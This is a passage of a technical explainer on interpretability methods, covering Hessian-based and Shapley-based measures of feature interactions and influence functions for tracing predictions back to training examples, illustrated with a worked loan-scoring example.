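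When the label was a sum of minimums and maximums, Integrated Hessians had a correlation of only 0.313, which was still the highest. This may be partly because the test counts all of a term like max(x1, x2) as interaction, although some of it is the separate effect of each feature. When scores were averaged over all examples, both Integrated Hessians and the plain Hessian ranked the pairs perfectly in both datasets. These methods therefore describe a model in general more reliably than they explain a single prediction.

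In real applications, the results are judged mostly by whether they make sense. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as between "movie" and "bad". This plausibly explains why only DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly.

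In another example, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the insults interact positively with one another. DistilBERT is already about 99.8% confident that the review is negative after the first insult, so each further one adds less to that confidence than it would alone. The positive interactions measure this shortfall, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the model treats several insults together as praise.

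The strongest real-world check concerns leukaemia drugs. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax was the most important drug, but its effect varied, and Integrated Hessians attributed part of the variation to a negative interaction with artemisinin. Separate data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their individual effects suggest. This is good evidence for one pair, but it tests both how well the network models the biology and how well Integrated Hessians explains the network.

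### When second derivatives add little

For confident image classifiers, the Hessian may hardly change the explanation. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) looked for the small change to an image that would most increase the loss, and used the size of the change at each pixel as that pixel's importance. Their CAFO method finds this change using only the gradient, while CASO also uses the Hessian.

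Their Hessian is that of the loss, not of the class score. In a ReLU network the scores are linear near any one image, but converting them to probabilities introduces a curve, so the loss has a nonzero Hessian even without smoothing. Singla and colleagues derive it exactly:

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

where p lists the class probabilities and each column of W is the gradient of one class score. They prove that when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes, this matrix has essentially one direction of curvature, which is the direction of the gradient. Adding the Hessian then lengthens the suggested change without altering the relative importance of the pixels.

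On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, CAFO and CASO gave nearly identical maps when the network was confident and clearly different ones when it was not. Singla and colleagues suspect that CASO is more faithful in the uncertain cases, but they didn't test this.

They also left open what happens with few classes, but the two-class case follows from their formula. The matrix reduces to p1p2 (w1 − w2)(w1 − w2)ᵀ, where w1 and w2 are the gradients of the two scores, and the gradient of the loss is also a multiple of w1 − w2. So for a ReLU network that only approves or refuses loans, this Hessian can never change which features look important, however uncertain the network is.

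This does not contradict the results for SmoothHess and Integrated Hessians, because the loss Hessian leaves out the network's folds and contains only the curvature from converting scores to probabilities. That conversion can create interactions by itself. If a model's log-odds are x1 + x2, the features are additive on that scale, but the probabilities at the four corners are 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, so the corner check gives −0.08. Anyone claiming that two features interact should therefore specify whether the interaction is in the score, the probability or the loss.

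### Curvature across a dataset

Second derivatives can also summarise a model's behaviour over many cases. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, give each feature four numbers:

- *Impact* is the average size of its slope.
- *Volatility* is the variance of its slope.
- *Non-linearity* is the average size of its own second derivative.
- *Interaction* is the average size of its mixed derivatives, added up over all other features.

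If past applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features, debt in the first lender's model would have an impact of 5, a volatility of 1.33, a non-linearity of 0 and an interaction of 4. Debt's slope varies between applicants, but not because of debt itself, so the variation must come from the other feature. The interaction score uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the features strengthen or weaken each other.

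Najafi and colleagues gave the method an easy test, using artificial loan data with one deliberate interaction. In a network that fitted the data almost perfectly (R² of 0.99), the method found a strong interaction between the right two features and no others. When they repeated the analysis during training, the simplest feature gained influence first, and the interaction stayed near zero for the first 60 passes through the data. A network too small for the task reached an R² of only 0.25, and its scores did not match the design of the data. A faithful method should produce this mismatch, because the small network had not learned the interaction.

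### Groups of pixels

Torop and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ImageNet image has about 10 billion pairs of input values, so a table of every pair would be too long to read. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Hessian to assemble pixels into a few groups.

The procedure starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution within a region outlined by a separate program. It calculates the mixed derivative between that pixel and every other pixel, and adds the pixels whose derivatives are above a threshold to the group. It repeats this from the added pixels until the group reaches a limit, usually 2,000 values. After building five groups, the method scores each one by averaging slopes along a line from a baseline. Mehrotra and colleagues don't use the Hessian for the scores, because saturation could make a strong interaction look weak.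 They also found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they replaced ReLU with a different smooth curve.

They tested the method on four networks and two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding ones and measured how far accuracy fell. H-Sets had the highest score in all eight cases. On ImageNet with the VGG network, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.32 for MoXI, a method based on Shapley values, and 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. Its lead over Integrated Gradients was much smaller on the bird photographs, for example 0.63 to 0.61 with ResNet. CAFO and CASO tied in all eight cases, which fits Singla and colleagues' theory.

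It is less clear how much of the success is due to second derivatives. With MobileNet on ImageNet, changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 kept the score between 0.37 and 0.41. Starting from random pixels instead of those that Integrated Gradients ranks highest made a bigger difference, reducing the score with VGG on the bird photographs from 0.65 to 0.50. The main experiments don't include a direct test, which would keep the same starting pixels and outlined regions but fill the groups without the Hessian.

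The threshold also admits only positive mixed derivatives, so an interaction in which two pixels cancel each other out, like the features in the XOR network, would not place them in the same group. A group's score adds up the influence of many of its subsets, so it measures the pixels' total contribution, including what they would contribute separately. H-Sets can therefore identify a bird's head as important without showing how much of that importance depends on the beak and the eye appearing together.

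## Can LIME and SHAP show interactions?

Ordinary LIME and SHAP do not show interactions separately. LIME's linear formula has no term for the joint effect of two features, so that effect ends up in the slopes or the errors. SHAP divides each joint effect among the features involved, so the refused applicant's 5 points for debt include half of the 4-point interaction.

This can make explanations look odd. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, though neither word is positive by itself. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) looks at a prediction of high demand for rental bicycles. SHAP listed winter as raising demand and the medium temperature as lowering it, but the model predicted high demand because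 the day was warm and dry for winter.

Comparing SHAP values across many people can reveal interactions that a single explanation doesn't show. With a clean record as the baseline, a debt of 1 gets a SHAP value of 3 for someone with no missed payments and 5 for the refused applicant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that the same debt can't get different values in a linear model, where a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature. Lundberg and colleagues looked for such differences in a mortality model trained on the health records of 9,932 people. They plotted each person's blood pressure against its SHAP value and coloured the points by age. High blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older people.

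### Adding product terms to LIME

The obvious remedy is to give LIME's formula a product term:

g = b0 + b1z1 + b2z2 + b12z1z2

For the lender's four on/off combinations, the best fit is 3z1 + 2z2 + 4z1z2. Its four coefficients, including an intercept of zero, match the four scores exactly, so the kernel width no longer matters.

But the number of pairs grows quickly. Including every pair raises the number of coefficients from 13 to 79 with 12 features, and from 101 to 5,051 with 100 features. An ordinary least-squares fit requires at least as many altered copies as coefficients, and many more if the fit is imperfect. A narrow kernel increases the number of copies needed, because a product term depends partly on copies with both features off, which get the least weight. Including every group of up to five features out of 100 would take over 79 million coefficients. The lasso can work with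 fewer copies than coefficients if most interactions are zero, but it still has to consider every possible interaction.

### When a third feature matters

The corner check gives a single answer when a model has two features. With more features, the answer can depend on which of the others are on. If v(S) is the score when only the features in S are on, the interaction between features i and j in the presence of S is

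Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Suppose another lender also asks about a recent bankruptcy, x3, which is either 0 or 1:

h(x1, x2, x3) = 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 + 6x1x2x3

An applicant with debts, missed payments and a bankruptcy scores 15. The interaction between debts and missed payments is 4 without a bankruptcy and 10 with one. An interaction index combines such values into one number for each pair of features.

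The Shapley Interaction Index, which Grabisch and Roubens put in its general form in 1999, is a weighted average:

Iij = ΣS |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! × Δij(S)

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j. The weights give each size of S the same total influence, so the index here is (4 + 10)/2 = 7. The index is zero for any pair that includes a feature the model ignores, but it doesn't satisfy completeness. For the first lender, the SHAP values of 5 and 4 plus the interaction of 4 add up to 13 instead of 9, because the SHAP values already include the interaction.

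### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues restore the total by subtraction. They arrange the results in a table, put half of each pair's index in each of its two off-diagonal entries, and define a feature's main effect as its SHAP value minus the other entries in its row. For the refused applicant, this gives main effects of 3 and 2 and two off-diagonal entries of 2:

| SHAP value being explained | Due to debt | Due to missed payments |
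|---|---|---|
| Debt: 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Missed payments: 4 | 2 | 2 |

The main effects are what each feature adds alone, whereas Integrated Hessians gives 4 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 in each off-diagonal entry. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains how to compute the interactions by running TreeSHAP twice, once with missed payments fixed as present and once with them fixed as absent. Debt's SHAP value is 7 in the first case and 3 in the second, and the interaction value is half the difference, or 2.

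In the mortality model, this separated the effect of blood pressure from its interaction with age. People with the same blood pressure had almost the same main effect, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the variation in their ordinary SHAP values.

The main effects are harder to interpret when three features interact. For the lender who asks about bankruptcy, bankruptcy gets a main effect of −1, even though a bankruptcy alone leaves the score unchanged. The pairwise interaction values include too much of the three-way term, so subtracting them from bankruptcy's SHAP value leaves a main effect that is too low.

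### Shapley-Taylor

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that avoids this. The user chooses the largest group size to report. If that size is two, each feature's main effect is what it adds to the baseline on its own. For each pair, the method puts all the features in a random order, switches on those that come before both members of the pair, calculates Δij, and averages the result over all orders.

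The bankruptcy comes before both the debts and the missed payments in a third of the orders, so this pair gets ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 10 = 6. The results for the applicant with all three problems are:

| | SHAP interaction values | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 2 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 2 |
| Bankruptcy | −1 | 0 |
| Debts and missed payments | 7 | 6 |
| Debts and bankruptcy | 3 | 2 |
| Missed payments and bankruptcy | 3 | 2 |
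| Total | 15 | 15 |

The pair entries in the first column combine the two off-diagonal values. For the original lender, Shapley-Taylor gives individual effects of 3 and 2 and a single interaction of 4.

Shapley-Taylor satisfies completeness and keeps larger interactions out of the main effects by dividing them among the pairs. As a result, a reader can't tell that the 6 consists of a true pairwise effect of 4 and a third of the three-way term. Reporting groups of three would separate them but would make the explanation longer.

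### Faith-Shap

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from KernelSHAP instead. It adds product terms to KernelSHAP's regression and keeps the weights, so the result matches the prediction and the baseline exactly and fits the scores in between as closely as that allows. If all the weights are equal, as in LIME with a very wide kernel, the same regression gives the Faith-Banzhaf index.

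Faith-Shap also gives 3, 2 and 4 for the original lender. With three features, it always gives the same results as SHAP interaction values, including the −1 for the bankruptcy, but the two can differ with four or more. It also satisfies completeness, but its main effects depend on the largest group size chosen. The bankruptcy's main effect is 2 when the formula has no interactions, −1 when it includes pairs and 0 when it also includes the three-way term.

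Tsai and colleagues argue for their index, Faith-Shap, with an example in which 11 people work on a task. A person working alone produces nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 unit of output and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap credits each person with 0.95 and each pair with −0.091, close to the actual effects of 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor credits each person with 0, because one person alone produces nothing, and must then give each pair a positive value, as if working together increased output. The Shapley Interaction Index gives each pair 0.

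Other examples favour Shapley-Taylor. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least two of three warning signs. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Shapley Interaction Index is then zero for every pair, because the interaction between two signs is positive when the third is absent and equally negative when it is present. SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap both give each sign ⅓ and each pair 0, although no sign leads to refusal on its own. Shapley-Taylor gives each sign 0 and each pair ⅓.

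Shapley-Taylor's main effects are easier to explain to a refused applicant than Faith-Shap's, since each is the effect of having one problem and no others. Faith-Shap is better for summarising how a model behaves over many combinations of features.

All these indices also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that Shapley-Taylor gives zero to features the model doesn't use if it is computed with the marginal value function, but not necessarily with the conditional one. The earlier model, for example, uses only debts. If debts and missed payments always occur together in the population, the conditional value is ½ with neither feature known and 1 otherwise. The corner check then gives 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½, which is an interaction between debts and missed payments even though the model never uses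 missed payments.

### Finite differences and derivatives

These indices are built from finite differences, which compare scores at separate points. If we divide the corner check by the rectangle's area and shrink the rectangle to a point, the result approaches the mixed derivative at that point. For the term 4x1²x2, the corner check gives 4 for the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the smaller move from (0.9, 0.9) to (1, 1), the corner check divided by the area is 7.6, close to the mixed derivative of 8 at (1, 1).

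Finite differences don't need a smooth model. If a decision tree adds 4 points only when debts and missed payments are both above 0.5, the finite difference across the four corners is 4, but the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists. Finite differences also suit yes/no features such as a bankruptcy, which can't change by a tiny amount. Like ordinary SHAP values, they ignore what happens between the corners and can depend on scores for combinations of features that no real borrower has.

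Dhamdhere and colleagues connect Shapley-Taylor interactions to derivatives. If each feature is present with some probability, the model's expected score is a smooth function of those probabilities, even for a decision tree. They prove that Shapley-Taylor is a Taylor expansion of this function, so its interactions come from derivatives of the expected score rather than of the model itself.

A single number can't show the shape of an interaction, such as whether the effect of debt rises steadily with missed payments or jumps at some point. *SAILS* (2026) fits smooth curves to a model's local effects to show that shape for pairs of features, though strong correlations and larger interactions limit its accuracy.

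### Archipelago and groups of features

*How does this interaction affect me?* introduced an early alternative, Archipelago, which separates finding interactions from scoring them. To find them, it calculates the corner check for each pair of features twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It averages the squares of the two results, then merges the strongest overlapping pairs into groups. Each group's score is the prediction with only that group at its actual values, minus the baseline prediction.

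For the refused applicant, the debts and missed payments form one group with a score of 9, which includes what each contributes alone as well as their 4-point interaction. Such scores are easier to interpret in text. Integrated Hessians found positive interactions between the insults in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", but Archipelago gives these words negative scores, as a reader would expect.

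Tests with a BERT language model compared each method's most extreme scores with people's ratings of how positive phrases were. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. But the ratings didn't measure how much the words in a phrase interacted, so the tests favoured methods that score the whole phrase. Mehrotra and colleagues still compared H-Sets with Archipelago in 2026.

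Archipelago can miss interactions because it checks each pair of features in only two settings, with the other features all absent or all present. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least three of five warning signs. For an applicant with all five, Archipelago would find no interactions, because any two signs have an interaction of zero in both settings. The method is based on the assumption that such cases are rare. In the Archipelago paper's tests on text and photographs, adding further settings changed the top-ranked pairs comparatively little.

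Xu and colleagues also use groups, but to keep explanations short. For their bicycle prediction, which used 10 features, a method that scores every possible combination returned 751 nonzero values. Their method, iSHAP, puts each feature in only one group, penalises large groups and calculates Shapley values for the groups. It grouped the day of the week with wind speed, and season with humidity and temperature, which makes the warm winter's day easy to see. To save time, iSHAP only considers groups linked by pairs whose average interaction passes a statistical test. The pairs in the two-of-three rule have an average interaction of zero if the third sign is present half the time, so iSHAP could miss them.

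### From 20 features to 1,000

The shapiq software calculates Shapley interactions for groups of any size, but Kang and colleagues note that its benchmark includes only datasets with at most 20 features. A prompt to a language model may have hundreds of words, too many to try every combination, so methods for prompts have to assume that most interactions are negligible.

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are far from zero and that these belong to small groups of features, usually fewer than five. Each group has one coefficient, the average of the model's outputs over all on/off combinations, with the output's sign flipped whenever an odd number of the group's features are on. For the original lender, the pair's coefficient is (0 − 3 − 2 + 9)/4 = 1, a quarter of the corner check.

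It then finds the large coefficients without checking every group:

1. Mask words in carefully chosen patterns and record the model's outputs. The patterns sort the coefficients into bins, and only the total in each bin is visible.
2. Repeat with shifted patterns, which flip the signs of some coefficients. If a bin holds only one large coefficient, its sequence of signs identifies the group it belongs to.
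3. Use an error-correcting code, like those that repair garbled messages, to read the sequence despite noise.
4. Subtract the coefficients already found and look for more.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions about Wikipedia articles and questions that require arithmetic using information from a passage. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random parts of the input were masked. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful by this measure than methods that score features individually, and it can handle about 1,000 features. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

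Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. The prompt described a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the original puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people. That is plausible, but rewording the prompt would test it better.

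SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that when a large group of features interacts strongly, most of its smaller subgroups do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this held for more than 80% of the subgroups checked. ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output from which features are masked, then calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy.

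The tests used reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso without interactions. Removing the features it ranked highest also changed the output over 20% more. The removal result matters because the faithfulness test masks about half of the input, which produces text unlike anything a person would write.

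SPEX and ProxySPEX can both fail when their assumptions don't hold. SPEX requires most interactions to be negligible, and ProxySPEX does poorly on functions like exclusive or, where the pair of features has a large coefficient but neither feature does alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees perform worse on functions without the nested structure. They add that even accurate lists of interactions are harder for people to understand than scores for single features.

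## Which training examples influenced a prediction?

Every method so far takes the trained model as given. Suppose the lender fitted its score by least squares to the records of past borrowers, each with a 0 or 1 for debts and for missed payments. Only four borrowers had both problems, and their recorded outcomes were 5, 6, 6 and 19. The joint term applies only to these four records, so the fitted model gives anyone with both problems their average, which is 9. If the 19 was a typing error and the lender deletes that record and refits the model, the refused applicant scores about 5.67 and gets the loan.

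No feature attribution can reveal this mistake, because if the four outcomes had all been 9, the function would have been exactly the same, and so would its gradient, LIME slopes and SHAP values.

The direct way to find a bad training record is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one record, trains the model again and measures how the score changes. Testing a million records this way takes a million retrainings. Influence functions use derivatives to estimate the change in score without retraining.

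### Deriving the influence function

The trained parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss J(θ) = (1/n) Σi L(zi, θ), where each zi is a training example with its outcome. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the parameters to θε, which minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). All gradients below are with respect to the parameters.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero: ∇J(θε) + ε ∇L(z, θε) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0: H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the parameter Hessian.
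3. Solve for the change in the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Use the chain rule to get the effect on the loss for a test example:

dL(ztest)/dε = −∇L(ztest)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average training loss, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. Explaining a score instead of a loss requires replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the score.

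The first step assumes that training has reached a minimum. The third assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, because otherwise H may have no inverse and the minimum may not be unique. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither.

### Removing one number from an average

The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the mean of the squared errors (θ − z)². At θ = 4, the gradient of the error for the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 and the Hessian is 2, so dθ/dε = 12/2 = 6, where ε is extra weight given to the 10. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, so the estimated change in the average is −¼ × 6 = −1.5, which gives 2.5. The exact average without the 10 is 2.

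The error arises because the influence function assumes a constant slope, while the true slope changes with the weight. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact minimum is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope is 6 at ε = 0 but 10.7 at ε = −¼, because reducing the weight on the 10 also reduces the total weight, so each further reduction moves the average more. The influence function uses 6 throughout. For an average of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so with 1,000 numbers the error is only 0.1%.

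The influence function can be inaccurate even with a large dataset. The lender may have a million records, but only four of them determine the score at (1, 1). The influence function predicts that removing the 19 would lower the applicant's score by (19 − 9)/4 = 2.5 points, to 6.5, and the applicant would still be refused. Refitting the model without the 19 gives 5.67, and the applicant would be approved. The estimate is worst for examples that have few others like them, and these are often the ones worth finding.

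### What the Hessian adds

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then left out each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, one at a time, and retrained the model. The predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

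"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also shows that leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training images look helpful. In a model that tells 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 then appears to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images can have a negative dot product. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s are harmful, because they look so unlike the test image that they make the model less sure it is a 7.

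Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring how strongly the other training examples resist a change. If the fitted weights were the same, the record of 19 in the lender's data would have the same gradient whether four or four thousand borrowers had both problems. With four thousand, removing one record would hardly move the score, and only the Hessian reflects this.

### Approximations for large models

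A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and large language models have billions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing the Hessian out by computing only the vector the formula needs, the inverse Hessian times the test gradient. An iterative solver can find this vector by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a trial vector. Each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, because it is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the trial vector. The dot product of the solver's result with each training example's gradient then gives that example's influence on the test example.

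The solver may need thousands of steps, so a second approach replaces the Hessian with something easier to invert. The most widely used version is EK-FAC, which Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, break down into stages:

- The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network itself as linear in its parameters.
- The block-diagonal form ignores curvature between different layers.
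- K-FAC replaces each layer's block with a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, as if the two were independent.
- EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again.

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full block has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have 10 million.

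Gradient projection methods such as TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar shorten each training gradient by multiplying it by random matrices, which roughly preserve dot products, and store the result. After one pass through the training data, they can handle many queries without recomputing the training gradients.

TracIn estimates influence without the Hessian. A single step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), which changes the test loss by about −η∇L(ztest)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it requires those checkpoints. The simpler variants GradDot and GradSim compare gradients in the final model only.

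*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Its measure is the linear datamodeling score, which is computed by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data, using the influence scores to predict the model's output for each subset, and taking the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The paper also introduces LoRIF itself, a projection method that stores each projected gradient as a product of thin matrices.

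| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large version | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small version | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| GradDot | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. GradDot's poor result is good evidence that curvature matters. But even the best correlation is only 0.39, so the rankings are a rough guide to the effect of retraining.

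Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Repeated retraining was impossible at that size, so they took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the model's answer rose. It rose by 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGRA. This test is weaker than retraining because it measures the effect of seeing an example again rather than the effect of training without it.

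### What influence functions estimate in neural networks

In a neural network, the Hessian may have no usable inverse, so practitioners add a small constant to its diagonal, which they call damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the resulting estimates with leave-one-out retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Bae and colleagues trace the gap to five causes:

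- *Starting point.* Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the influence function describes a small move away from the present one.
- *Damping.* The added constant penalises large changes, so it keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- *Early stopping.* If training stopped before the minimum, further training would change the parameters even with no example removed.
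- *Linearisation.* This is the straight-line error that gave 2.5 instead of 2.
- *Solver error.* The inverse Hessian is only approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the gap, and for most networks the other two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function.

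They argue that the answer is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which seems right. A lender can use influence scores to choose which old records to check by hand. But if an applicant asks whether a neural network retrained without the bad record would have approved the loan, the influence function may not give the answer.

### Do better Hessians give better scores?

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate Hessian is worth computing when solver error is such a small part of the gap. They used networks that classified 8 × 8 images of digits and were small enough for them to compute the true Hessian. For each setting, they chose 100 random halves of the training data and retrained on each with 50 random seeds, about 5,000 retrainings in all. Averaging over seeds removes much of the randomness that makes leave-one-out tests hard to interpret.

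More accurate Hessians generally gave better influence scores. The true Hessian did best or roughly tied for best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal form, EK-FAC and K-FAC. But the size of an approximation error was a poor guide to how much it reduced the quality of the scores. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the true Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the total loss in quality. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5% of the loss in quality. The networks tested were tiny, so the pattern may differ in language models.

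Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian in another way. They randomly sample parameters near their trained values, mostly where the training loss is low, and record the loss on every training and test example for each sample. The influence of a training example on a test example is minus the covariance of their losses across the samples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

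The average of four numbers shows why this works. If θ varies around 4 with probability proportional to exp(−Σ(θ − zi)²), its variance is 1/8, and its covariance with the loss on the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) × 1/8 = −1.5. Giving the 10 one more unit of weight should therefore raise the average by 1.5, and removing it should lower it by 1.5. The ordinary influence function gives the same estimates.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and GradSim. But EK-FAC was about five times faster, and it was more accurate when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster for 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but Kreer and colleagues did no retraining at that size to check its accuracy.

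### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the need for a minimum altogether. Training is a series of updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. MAGIC starts from the final prediction and works backwards through the updates, using the chain rule to find how much the example weights at each step affected the prediction. Adding up these contributions for each example gives the exact derivative of the prediction with respect to that example's weight.

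Ilyas and Engstrom also change the question, asking how a particular model would have turned out with different training examples. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, because otherwise two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and no method can attribute that random difference to the data.

MAGIC was tested by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Those methods aim to predict the average over many random seeds, so testing them on a single run may explain part of their failure. The results still show that derivatives can predict very accurately how removing training data affects a neural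 network.

MAGIC still has the straight-line error. An exact derivative would again predict 2.5 for the average without the 10. In the tests, accuracy fell as more data was removed. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe.

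The amount of computation depends on the number of predictions to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data with one backward calculation, but only for one test prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation for each such calculation at three to five times that of training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 prediction, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time stays roughly constant as the number of predictions grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. A lender could use MAGIC for one disputed refusal but hardly for every applicant.

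### Tests with known answers

Another way to test these methods is to teach a model something that only certain documents contain, then see whether the methods find those documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, did well throughout.

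Yu and colleagues found that a few words in each document carried the evidence and that the rest of the text obscured it. Part of the problem is that the usual training loss scales each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so a word predicted with 99% confidence counts for very little. They switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words). With these changes, simple gradient dot products found 100% of the correct documents in one hard setting, up from 1%.

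However, a low score for a supporting document can be correct. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change almost nothing, so its leave-one-out influence should be close to zero. This benchmark therefore tests how well the methods find sources more than how well they predict the effect of removing one.

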